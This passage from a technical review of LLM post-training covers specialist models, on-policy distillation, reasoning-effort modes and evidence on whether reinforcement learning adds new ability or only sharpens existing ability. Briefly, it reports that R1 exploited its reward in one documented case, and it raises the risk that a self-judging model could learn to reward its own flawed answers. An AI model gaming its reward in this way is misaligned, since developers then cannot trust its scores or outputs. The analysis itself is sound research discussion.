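A later training stage can damage skills that a model learned in an earlier one. R1's score on C-Eval, a Chinese-language knowledge test, fell from 91.9% to 86.4% in the third stage and recovered only in the fourth. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai trained its open-weight model of the same name. The model goes through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks (multi-step work with tools) and finally on general requests. In a final step, copies of the model saved after earlier stages act as teachers to help it recover skills it has partly lost.

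*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a change in the structure of DeepSeek's training pipeline for two open-weight models, V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion). Their predecessor, V3.2, went through a stage of mixed reinforcement learning, in which it practised many kinds of tasks at once. DeepSeek removed that stage and now trains a separate specialist for each domain, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist starts from the base model, learns from high-quality examples in its domain and then goes through GRPO with rewards designed for that domain. A final round of distillation combines the specialists.

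This arrangement lets a team change the rewards for coding without retraining the mathematics specialist, and a failed run affects only one domain. Other developers have adopted it too. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a coding model made from five specialists, including one for web search and one for command-line work.

### Scoring work that has no correct answer

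A mathematics specialist can learn from a program that checks its answers, but no simple program can judge a letter of complaint. For tasks like this, R1 relied on reward models that output a single number. V4 uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer to score it. DeepSeek supplies a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. For the letter, the criteria might be that it explains what went wrong and requests a specific remedy.

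The model in training also acts as the judge. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the model's judging as well as its answering, so that the two skills improve together. DeepSeek reports that this works better than conventional reward models and needs only a small set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new cases.

When a model grades its own work, the same flaw in its judgment might lead it to both write bad arguments and reward them. A rubric reduces this risk by tying the score to stated criteria, but the model still decides whether an answer meets them. DeepSeek had to limit preference rewards to 400 steps for R1, so it would be useful to know how long the new method can run before the model starts to exploit it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the scoring as highly robust but gives no measurements.

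### Reasoning-effort modes

R1 determined the length of its own reasoning traces. With newer models, the user can choose how much the model reasons, since a long trace costs money and a simple request rarely needs one. V4 has three modes. Non-think answers without a trace, Think High reasons before answering, and Think Max reasons for as long as seems useful.

DeepSeek creates the modes during reinforcement learning by training separate specialists with different length penalties and different limits on the amount of text. A specialist with a heavy penalty has to solve problems in fewer tokens, while one with a light penalty can check its work repeatedly. In the final model, the format of the response distinguishes the modes. Think Max also puts an instruction at the start of the conversation, which includes the phrase "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and directs the model to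 write out every step and rejected idea. DeepSeek does not separate the effect of this instruction from that of the training.

More reasoning effort can partly make up for a model's smaller size. With a larger thinking budget, V4-Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks, but it does worse on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks. A longer trace helps a model work through a problem but cannot supply facts the model never learned.

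Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has low, high and max effort levels. *Kimi K3* (2026) says only that reinforcement learning covered several effort levels across general, agentic and coding domains. According to Neurohive's longer *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot gives each problem a token budget and a score of −1 to any answer that exceeds it. Training begins with a large budget, which Moonshot then shrinks to get versions that use fewer tokens. If a problem starts with 20,000 tokens, for example, a later version might have to solve it in 10,000. This limit is sharper than DAPO's gradual length penalty.

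GLM-5 models use max reasoning effort by default, but users can choose high instead or turn thinking off, according to the GLM team's code repository, *GLM 5*.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep old traces in a long conversation. V3.2 deleted them whenever the user sent a new message, so in a long coding session the model had to work out its plan again each time. V4 keeps all its traces when using tools but still deletes old ones in ordinary chat, where they are less useful.

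### On-policy distillation

Once the specialists are ready, on-policy distillation combines them. The student, which will become the released model, writes an answer to a question. The specialist for that subject computes next-token probabilities at each position in the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, so the student gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which it will have to do in use. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, and the teacher can give feedback on every token. This feedback is much more detailed than in GRPO, which gives each answer a single score.

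DeepSeek gives the quantity to minimize as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist number $i$, $N$ is the number of specialists (more than ten for V4) and $w_i$ is the weight given to each. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At a single position it equals

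$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$, $q(v)$ is the teacher's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}=-0.29+0.80=0.51$$

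The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. If training moves the student to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.15, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. Most of the 0.51 comes from the second token, to which the student gives five times the probability that the teacher does. Reverse divergence mainly penalizes the student for writing things the teacher would not write. It penalizes the student less for neglecting one of several continuations that the teacher might produce.

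The formula adds up the divergences from all the specialists, but DeepSeek explains that the student learns from whichever one is relevant to the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem. Otherwise the student would also be trained to match the coding specialist on algebra, where that specialist is probably weaker.

### Why DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary

The training program can estimate the divergence with less computation by using only the token that the student wrote. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's, and uses the result as the token's advantage in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. In the example, the first token gets ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 and the second gets ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The student writes each of them half the time, so the average is −0.51, which is the divergence with its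 sign reversed. The estimate is therefore right on average, but any single sample is far from that average.

The problem is worse with a real vocabulary. V4's has more than 100,000 tokens, and each sample gives the teacher's probability for only one of them. If the student writes a token to which the teacher assigns a low probability, the update makes that token less likely and raises the others according to the probabilities the student already assigns them. It doesn't use the teacher's probabilities for those other tokens. A comparison across the full vocabulary includes them at every position. DeepSeek says the single-token method gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable.

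Storing the teacher's probabilities for the full comparison would take an enormous amount of space, because there are more than 100,000 of them for every token of every answer. DeepSeek instead saves the teacher's last internal state at each position, which is a much shorter list of numbers, and passes it through the teacher's output layer when it needs the probabilities. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so that each graphics chip has to hold only one teacher's output layer at a time.

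Other developers have used the single-token estimate successfully. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists this way, although the team's software could compare the full vocabulary. According to Neurohive, Kimi K3 also uses the single-token ratio but clips it to limit the effect of any one surprising token. Averaging an update over many tokens also reduces the effect of noise. These successes show that a team without DeepSeek's engineering can still use the general method, but they don't refute DeepSeek's claim, since both teams may have had to work around instability.

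### Kimi K3 and GLM-5 compared with V4

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and the most regular training pipeline of the group. Moonshot first fine-tunes the model on a large set of examples, many of them long agent tasks carried out by specialized versions of earlier Kimi models. It then trains nine specialists, one for each combination of three domains (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and three effort levels. Finally, it distills the nine into one model, using the specialist that matches each task's domain and effort level as the teacher. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot built all nine teachers itself.

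| | R1 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | One model, two rounds | One model, three kinds of task in turn | Separate specialists by domain and effort | Nine specialists, three domains by three effort levels |
| Final step | More reinforcement learning | Distillation from earlier stages | Distillation from more than ten teachers | Distillation from nine teachers |
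| Effort settings | None | Off, high, max | Non-think, Think High, Think Max | Low, high, max |

Training for all three 2026 models ends with on-policy distillation. In GLM-5, this step is mainly meant to prevent forgetting, but V4 and K3 depend on it to assemble the whole model, so a weakness in the method would matter more for them.

### Where on-policy distillation falls short

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of teacher on mathematics and code: larger models, and copies of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning. After 200 updates, training had removed 96.2% of the student's disagreement with the copies but only 25.1% of its disagreement with the larger models.

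*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in test scores. Students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters learned a lot from teachers trained from the same starting model, and little from larger teachers with higher scores. The related teachers' strongest corrections to the student often came at the start of a sentence or where the reasoning changed direction, while the larger teachers' fell more often on technical content, such as digits and mathematical facts. It may be easier for a small student to learn when to check its work than to learn new facts.

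These results favour how DeepSeek and Moonshot use distillation, because their specialist models are closely related to the student model. They are less encouraging for a team that hopes to use the same method to learn from another developer's larger model.

The student also has to be reasonably competent before this training starts. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that students did not reliably improve when they trained only on problems they were failing. The same set-up raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points under other conditions, so a programming error is unlikely to be the cause. The teacher gives probabilities for continuing the student's text, so if that text contains a mistake, the most likely continuation may follow from it. Hong and colleagues found that a weak student can drift into incoherent text that its teacher cannot correct. First training the student on the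 teacher's own writing helped prevent this, even when it did not immediately raise the student's scores.

Distillation has limits even when training goes well. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a distilled student's accuracy in one attempt never reached the share of problems that the student could solve at least once in many attempts before distillation. Low divergence from the teacher also does not reliably indicate progress. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merged specialists in tasks that combine images and text. The average score stayed between 69.4 and 69.7 from update 75 to update 200, while the divergence fell by more than a third.

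Merging several teachers can also work better for some skills than for others. *On-Policy Transition Distillation* (2026) distilled three specialist teachers into a 1.5-billion-parameter student. With the standard method, the student matched the coding teacher but closed only 70% of the gap to the mathematics teacher and 65% of the gap to the instruction-following teacher. An average score could hide these differences.

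The most serious concern is that distillation can make a model worse outside the training tasks. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained mathematics teachers from Qwen3-8B and distilled each into a fresh copy of the same model. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on tests close to the training data, but on harder competition problems they scored an average of 8.6 percentage points below the original Qwen3-8B.

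The teachers had lost even more, 11.4 points, and the researchers partly used those losses to decide which tests counted as outside the training range, so some decline was built into the comparison. The researchers' test with Qwen3-32B, a larger teacher generally stronger than the student, avoids much of this problem. The students reached 99% of its scores on the familiar tests but still ended 3 points below their starting level on the harder ones.

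Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model can combine skills it was taught separately. One student learned coding and long-document reading from different teachers and improved at both. But on coding questions that required reading a lot of code, it did about as well as before training and worse than either teacher. This seems to conflict with *Kimi K3*, which reports that post-training helped the model combine skills in new ways. However, K3 is hundreds of times larger than Qwen3-8B, and its training tasks are far more varied. The forgetting in the Qwen experiments disappeared when the researchers used both a more capable teacher and broader data, so narrow training data may explain much of the difference.

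The same study partly supports DeepSeek's decision to drop mixed reinforcement learning. Students with several mathematics teachers lost 11.2 points on the harder problems, while models trained on the same mixture by reinforcement learning lost 15.7. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek's other argument, that distillation avoids the damage caused by merging the specialists' parameters directly. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) merged specialists that shared a base model, calculating the new parameters one layer at a time with no further training. The merged model was close to each specialist and more accurate on average than any of them. If this also works for very large models, the final stage could need much less compute.

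### What the reports leave out

These reports give the order of the stages, but an outsider would have to work out most of what each stage contains independently. R1's paper discloses the most, though it does not come with the training data. It gives the training settings and the size of the reward models' training sets, and its supplement documents a case in which the model exploited its reward.

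*DeepSeek-V4* gives less detail about post-training. It says the GRPO settings are close to those in DeepSeek's earlier work. It does not publish the specialists' training questions or examples, the rubrics, the length penalties or the weights in the distillation formula. It does print the full Think Max instruction, but users would have needed it to run the mode anyway. Moonshot released K3's weights, some of its training software and a description of how it collected the data, but not the datasets. Another team could not easily recreate K3's starting examples from that description, because Moonshot made them with specialized versions of its own earlier models.

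Failed runs are the hardest part to reconstruct. DeepSeek says that merging parameters, mixed reinforcement learning and single-token estimates all caused problems, but it does not show the runs behind these conclusions. Other teams therefore cannot tell whether an approach failed because of the method itself, the scale or poor settings, and may have to repeat the experiments.

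## New ability or ability the base model already had

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any example solutions. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Alternatively, the base model may have already been able to solve most of the test problems, but only once in many attempts, and training may have made it reliable. Researchers call this second kind of improvement sharpening.

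If reasoning training mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has, a team that applies DeepSeek's training method to a weaker base model will get a weaker reasoning model, however carefully it follows the method. To copy DeepSeek's results, the team would need an equally good base model, and even open-weight developers seldom publish the data they used to train theirs.

### Pass@k

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers (at least k of them), count the number c that are correct, and estimate

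$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Putting c/n into the simpler formula gives 0.44, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%. After training, the model always solves one problem and never solves the other, so the trained model scores 50% on both measures. It is ten times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model scores higher when both get 14 or more attempts.

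Researchers use pass@64 to find out which problems a model can solve at all when given 64 attempts. A high score isn't much use to someone who cannot tell which of the 64 answers is right.

### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Programming and visual reasoning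 showed the same pattern.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. The narrowing did occur in this run, but stopping early would have avoided most of it.

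Comparing the problems each model solved shows the overlap more directly. On the 2024 AIME, the trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved the same 19 plus four more. In a stretch of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two AIME problems.

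Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and the choice made little difference. With each one, the trained model's accuracy stayed about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do, these algorithms leave much of that ability unused. A model distilled from R1 did beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning falls short because the model explores by sampling from what pretraining taught it. Samples far from that are usually nonsense and score zero, so training keeps pushing the model back towards familiar solutions.

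### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

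They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version that Yu and colleagues had trained using DAPO. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The two models differed little on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

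Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. On the 2024 AIME, they removed problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning, then examined the remaining problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. In five of six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. Six cases is a small sample, but an 8B judge may also reject base-model solutions that are correct but badly written. Programming should give a clearer answer, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, but the evidence there conflicts. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained ones, while Wen and colleagues cite another project, AceReason-Nemotron, whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems.

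Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though the checker grades only the answers. Suppose 30% of a model's traces are sound. Sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. The average score is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a sound trace gets an average advantage of +1.0 and an unsound one −0.43. The argument works, but it isn't evidence against sharpening, because the training in this example makes sound reasoning more frequent in a model that already produces it 30% of the time.

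### When training widens what a model can solve

Perhaps the runs in these comparisons were too short or too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA, tested this in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They penalized drift from a reference model, which they replaced periodically. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed to solve however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and on some mathematics tests pass@k at large k still fell. The starting model was itself distilled from R1, so R1 may already have had the abilities that were new to the smaller model.

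*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why unfamiliar tasks behave differently. The team used a network small enough that they could fully control its pretraining. They taught it to recognize handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then continued training with GRPO. Training on the common digits narrowed the range of images it could classify. Training on the rare digits widened the range at first, but the network gradually forgot the common ones and the gain reversed. The range did not narrow when they started from an untrained network. On this account, long training helps with unfamiliar puzzles because the model has little to forget there. It has a lot to forget in mathematics, and that forgetting can hide real progress on hard problems. A digit classifier is very different from a reasoning model, but the team also found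 that reinforcement learning left language models' internal features mostly unchanged from pretraining.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes pass@256 problem by problem. If a model gets one of eight answers right, its chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1 in 8. Its pass@256 is then already practically 100%, so further training on that problem cannot raise it. Only problems where all eight answers are wrong leave room for improvement, and those problems provide GRPO with no training signal.

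Chen and colleagues scored wrong answers −1 and skipped GRPO's comparison with the group average, so a group of eight wrong answers still made the model less likely to repeat them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on such groups, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Under ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training questions, accuracy on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

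They then built a method that gives most of the weight to unsolved problems. On OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while plain training lowered it to 68.7%. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 37.1%, slightly below GRPO's 39.6%. The narrowing therefore seems to depend largely on which problems the training emphasizes. It is harder to tell whether the newly solved problems show new ability. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the problems classed as "unsolvable" include some that the base model was merely very unlikely to solve.

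These experiments used small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the R1-Zero approach on a trillion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Ant Group. Early in training, pass@1024 and pass@1 both rose. Later, pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that training first discovers and then sharpens, but by "discovers" they mean that it unlocks abilities that pretraining left dormant. Their result is therefore closer to the sharpening view than it may sound.

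*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a rough consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new abilities at the edge of the model's competence.

### Tasks with tools

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their developers' released versions on agent tasks. Post-training might add the most on such tasks, because base models' training data contains far fewer records of agents using tools than it does mathematics and code. The base models were given a simple prompt and a lenient way to call tools. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the base version of Gemma 4 31B completed about 88% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56% for the released version. The released version was more consistent,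 completing 26% of tasks on every attempt, while the base version completed none every time.

Larger models showed the effect sooner. On WebShop, the 31B base model overtook its post-trained counterpart after about three attempts, whereas the 4B base model had not done so after 128. The comparison is limited because the developers' post-training includes much besides reinforcement learning, and because the main tests switched off the released models' thinking mode, which reasoning training is meant to produce. Even so, the base models already had a surprising amount of the skill.

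### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), provides the strongest evidence that a rising score need not mean learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers and 24 when they rewarded a particular wrong answer to each question. The same treatments mostly failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

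A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping. The effects of random rewards should cancel out over many answers, but clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, which leaves a slight push towards whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short program as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers are more accurate when it does. During training, the share of answers containing such a program rose from 65% to over 90%. The other model families had no equally useful habit to strengthen.

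Some of the gain may also come from better answer formatting. Checkers usually look for the final answer in a box, and a base model sometimes solves a problem without boxing the answer properly. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher on every test when any correct boxed answer counted, wherever it appeared. They attributed the quick gains from short training partly to better instruction following. This varies by model, however. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) sorted the mistakes of the newer Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 and found that formatting accounted for only 1.8 percentage points, and that reinforcement learning mainly reduced reasoning errors.

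### Leaked test questions

Qwen2.5's training data may also have included the MATH-500 test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in more than half the cases, compared with about 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of questions published after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model completed none. When the team trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, correct rewards improved the model but random ones did not.

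This weakens several kinds of claim from 2025, especially in papers that reported large gains on Qwen2.5 from a single training example, or from rewards that needed no correct answers, and tested only on MATH-500 or similar older sets. If random rewards give most of the same improvement, such a result is weak evidence for the new method. It also weakens claims that a small team had reproduced R1-Zero cheaply on Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO experiments used this model family too, but leakage would not easily explain their main finding, which was about wasted tokens.

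DAPO's results are more convincing. Its headline score is on the 2024 AIME, which took place before Qwen2.5 was released, so the questions could have been in Qwen2.5's training data. But the increase from 30% to 50% compares training methods on the same base model, and Wen and colleagues found that the trained model also reasoned better on the 2025 exam. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek's own base model, so the Qwen findings do not directly apply to it.

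Leakage is also a problem for the sharpening argument. A base model that has memorized a solution will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts, which raises its pass@256 without showing any ability to reason. Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on MATH-500 was 96% before any reinforcement learning, and Wen and colleagues point out that nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much of a score like that is recall. But Yue and colleagues saw the same narrowing with Llama 3.1 8B, so leakage in Qwen cannot be the whole explanation.

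### Mid-training

Much of the difference between Qwen and Llama probably arises before reinforcement learning starts. Developers often add a stage called mid-training between general pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller dataset with a larger share of mathematics, code and worked solutions.

Zengzhi Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *OctoThinker*. They took Llama 3.2 base models, which respond poorly to R1-Zero-style training, and trained them further on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion more that emphasized written reasoning. After the same reinforcement learning, the modified Llama models came close to Qwen2.5 models of similar size, while the original Llama models lagged far behind. Someone copying reasoning training can therefore improve a weak base model without pretraining a new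 one, though doing so here took far more text than reinforcement learning uses.

Whether training sharpens may also depend on when the model sees worked solutions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to unfinished base models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper's hypothesis is that sharpening happens when a model has already been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, which leaves reinforcement learning little to discover. This can explain only part of the sharpening, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in mathematics models that had no such fine-tuning, unless Qwen's undisclosed mid-training data contained something equivalent. Also, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the crossover, which sometimes took hundreds in Yue and colleagues' tests.

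*Ring-Zero* gives the clearest measure of how much the base model matters. Tang and colleagues ran the same first stage of training on two base models from the same family. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while the 104-billion-parameter model was at 72% after 5,200. Tang and colleagues describe pretraining as a rigid upper bound and say that reinforcement learning cannot supply a proof technique that was missing from the data. Their curves support a weaker claim, that performance plateaued in one training set-up. Still, a team that copied this recipe exactly on the smaller model would have scored 17 points lower.

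### From checked answers to open-ended tasks

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check, so a copier also needs to know whether gains in mathematics carry over. Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the training questions from that of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, always with PPO, and changed only the prompts and the scoring:

| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
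|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |

Training on math problems with checked answers improved coding as much as any other training did. It also improved conversation, but far less than training on conversation did. Part of the gain in conversation may come from the model learning to respond like an assistant, which an untuned base model often doesn't do. Training on more checkable questions didn't help. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

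More surprisingly, chat training, which used no reference answers, raised MATH-500 scores almost exactly as much as training on mathematics did. We would expect this if both brought out an ability the base model already had. Yin and colleagues suggest another reason, that a good reward model may detect correct reasoning when it scores an answer. Training with checked answers still did slightly better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on three years of AIME, against 11.7% without them. These were short runs on a small model, with answers of at most 3,072 tokens, so they don't show whether chat training could replace the long runs behind a model like R1.

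A model's own probabilities can provide the score when a question has a reference answer that no program can match reliably, such as a written explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, reward a reasoning trace according to how much more likely it makes the reference answer. On Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. It still favours answers that resemble the reference, so it suits explanations better than poems.

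Factual recall also improves, although reinforcement learning on reasoning adds no facts. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested models on what medical codes stand for. R1 got 78% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 54%. When a prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy of codes step by step, V3's score rose to 72% and R1's barely changed. V3 evidently had much of the information already but did not retrieve it effectively without the prompt.

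Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts it did not know and tested it on common facts it had repeatedly failed to recall. It got 10.1% of these right after reinforcement learning but only 1% after fine-tuning on the same training facts, so the gain was not just luck on a second try. Most of the gain came from having the model generate fresh attempts throughout training. GRPO did no better than fine-tuning on the model's correct attempts, as long as the team kept drawing new attempts from the latest version of the model.

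## Training on another model's written reasoning

A model can also learn to reason from text that another model wrote. The developer saves a teacher model's reasoning traces and answers, then trains a weaker student model to reproduce them. This is the simplest form of distillation and usually the cheapest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

### The training signal

Most teams first discard traces that end in a wrong answer, using the same kind of checker as in reinforcement learning. They then fine-tune the student with the next-token loss from pretraining. *MI-Distillation* (2026) gives this loss for a whole trace. Written out token by token, it is

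$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, $n$ is the length of the teacher's text and $p_\theta$ is the student's probability. Take the earlier example about multiples of 3 and 5, where the trace reaches 53 and continues with "Wait". A student that tends to stop there and answer 53 might give "Wait" a probability of 0.02, which makes the loss at that token 3.9. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

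Distillation gives the student a target for every token, so an answer of 8,000 tokens provides 8,000 targets, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single score. The student can also learn from solutions to problems it would never have solved itself. But the loss treats all tokens alike, so the student learns the teacher's phrasing and mistakes along with its method.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

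DeepSeek released six students alongside R1. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives about the same size for the mixture of reasoning and general examples in R1's own third stage, so this was probably the same dataset. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores:

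| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 2029 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 1691 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 1633 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 1481 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 1189 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 1205 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
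| GPT-4o (for comparison) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 759 |

AIME scores dropped most between the smallest student models. The student with 14 billion parameters scored 2.9 points lower than the one with 32 billion, while the student with 1.5 billion scored 26.6 points lower than the one with 7 billion. The base model also mattered, since the Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored slightly lower than the Qwen student with 32 billion.

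Training on R1's traces made a model with 1.5 billion parameters much better at competition mathematics, but didn't give it a large model's knowledge of science. It solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on the science test GPQA and on the programming test LiveCodeBench, where it scored 16.9% to GPT-4o's 32.9%. DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a model this small could outperform the best closed non-reasoning models, which it did only on some tests.

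### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

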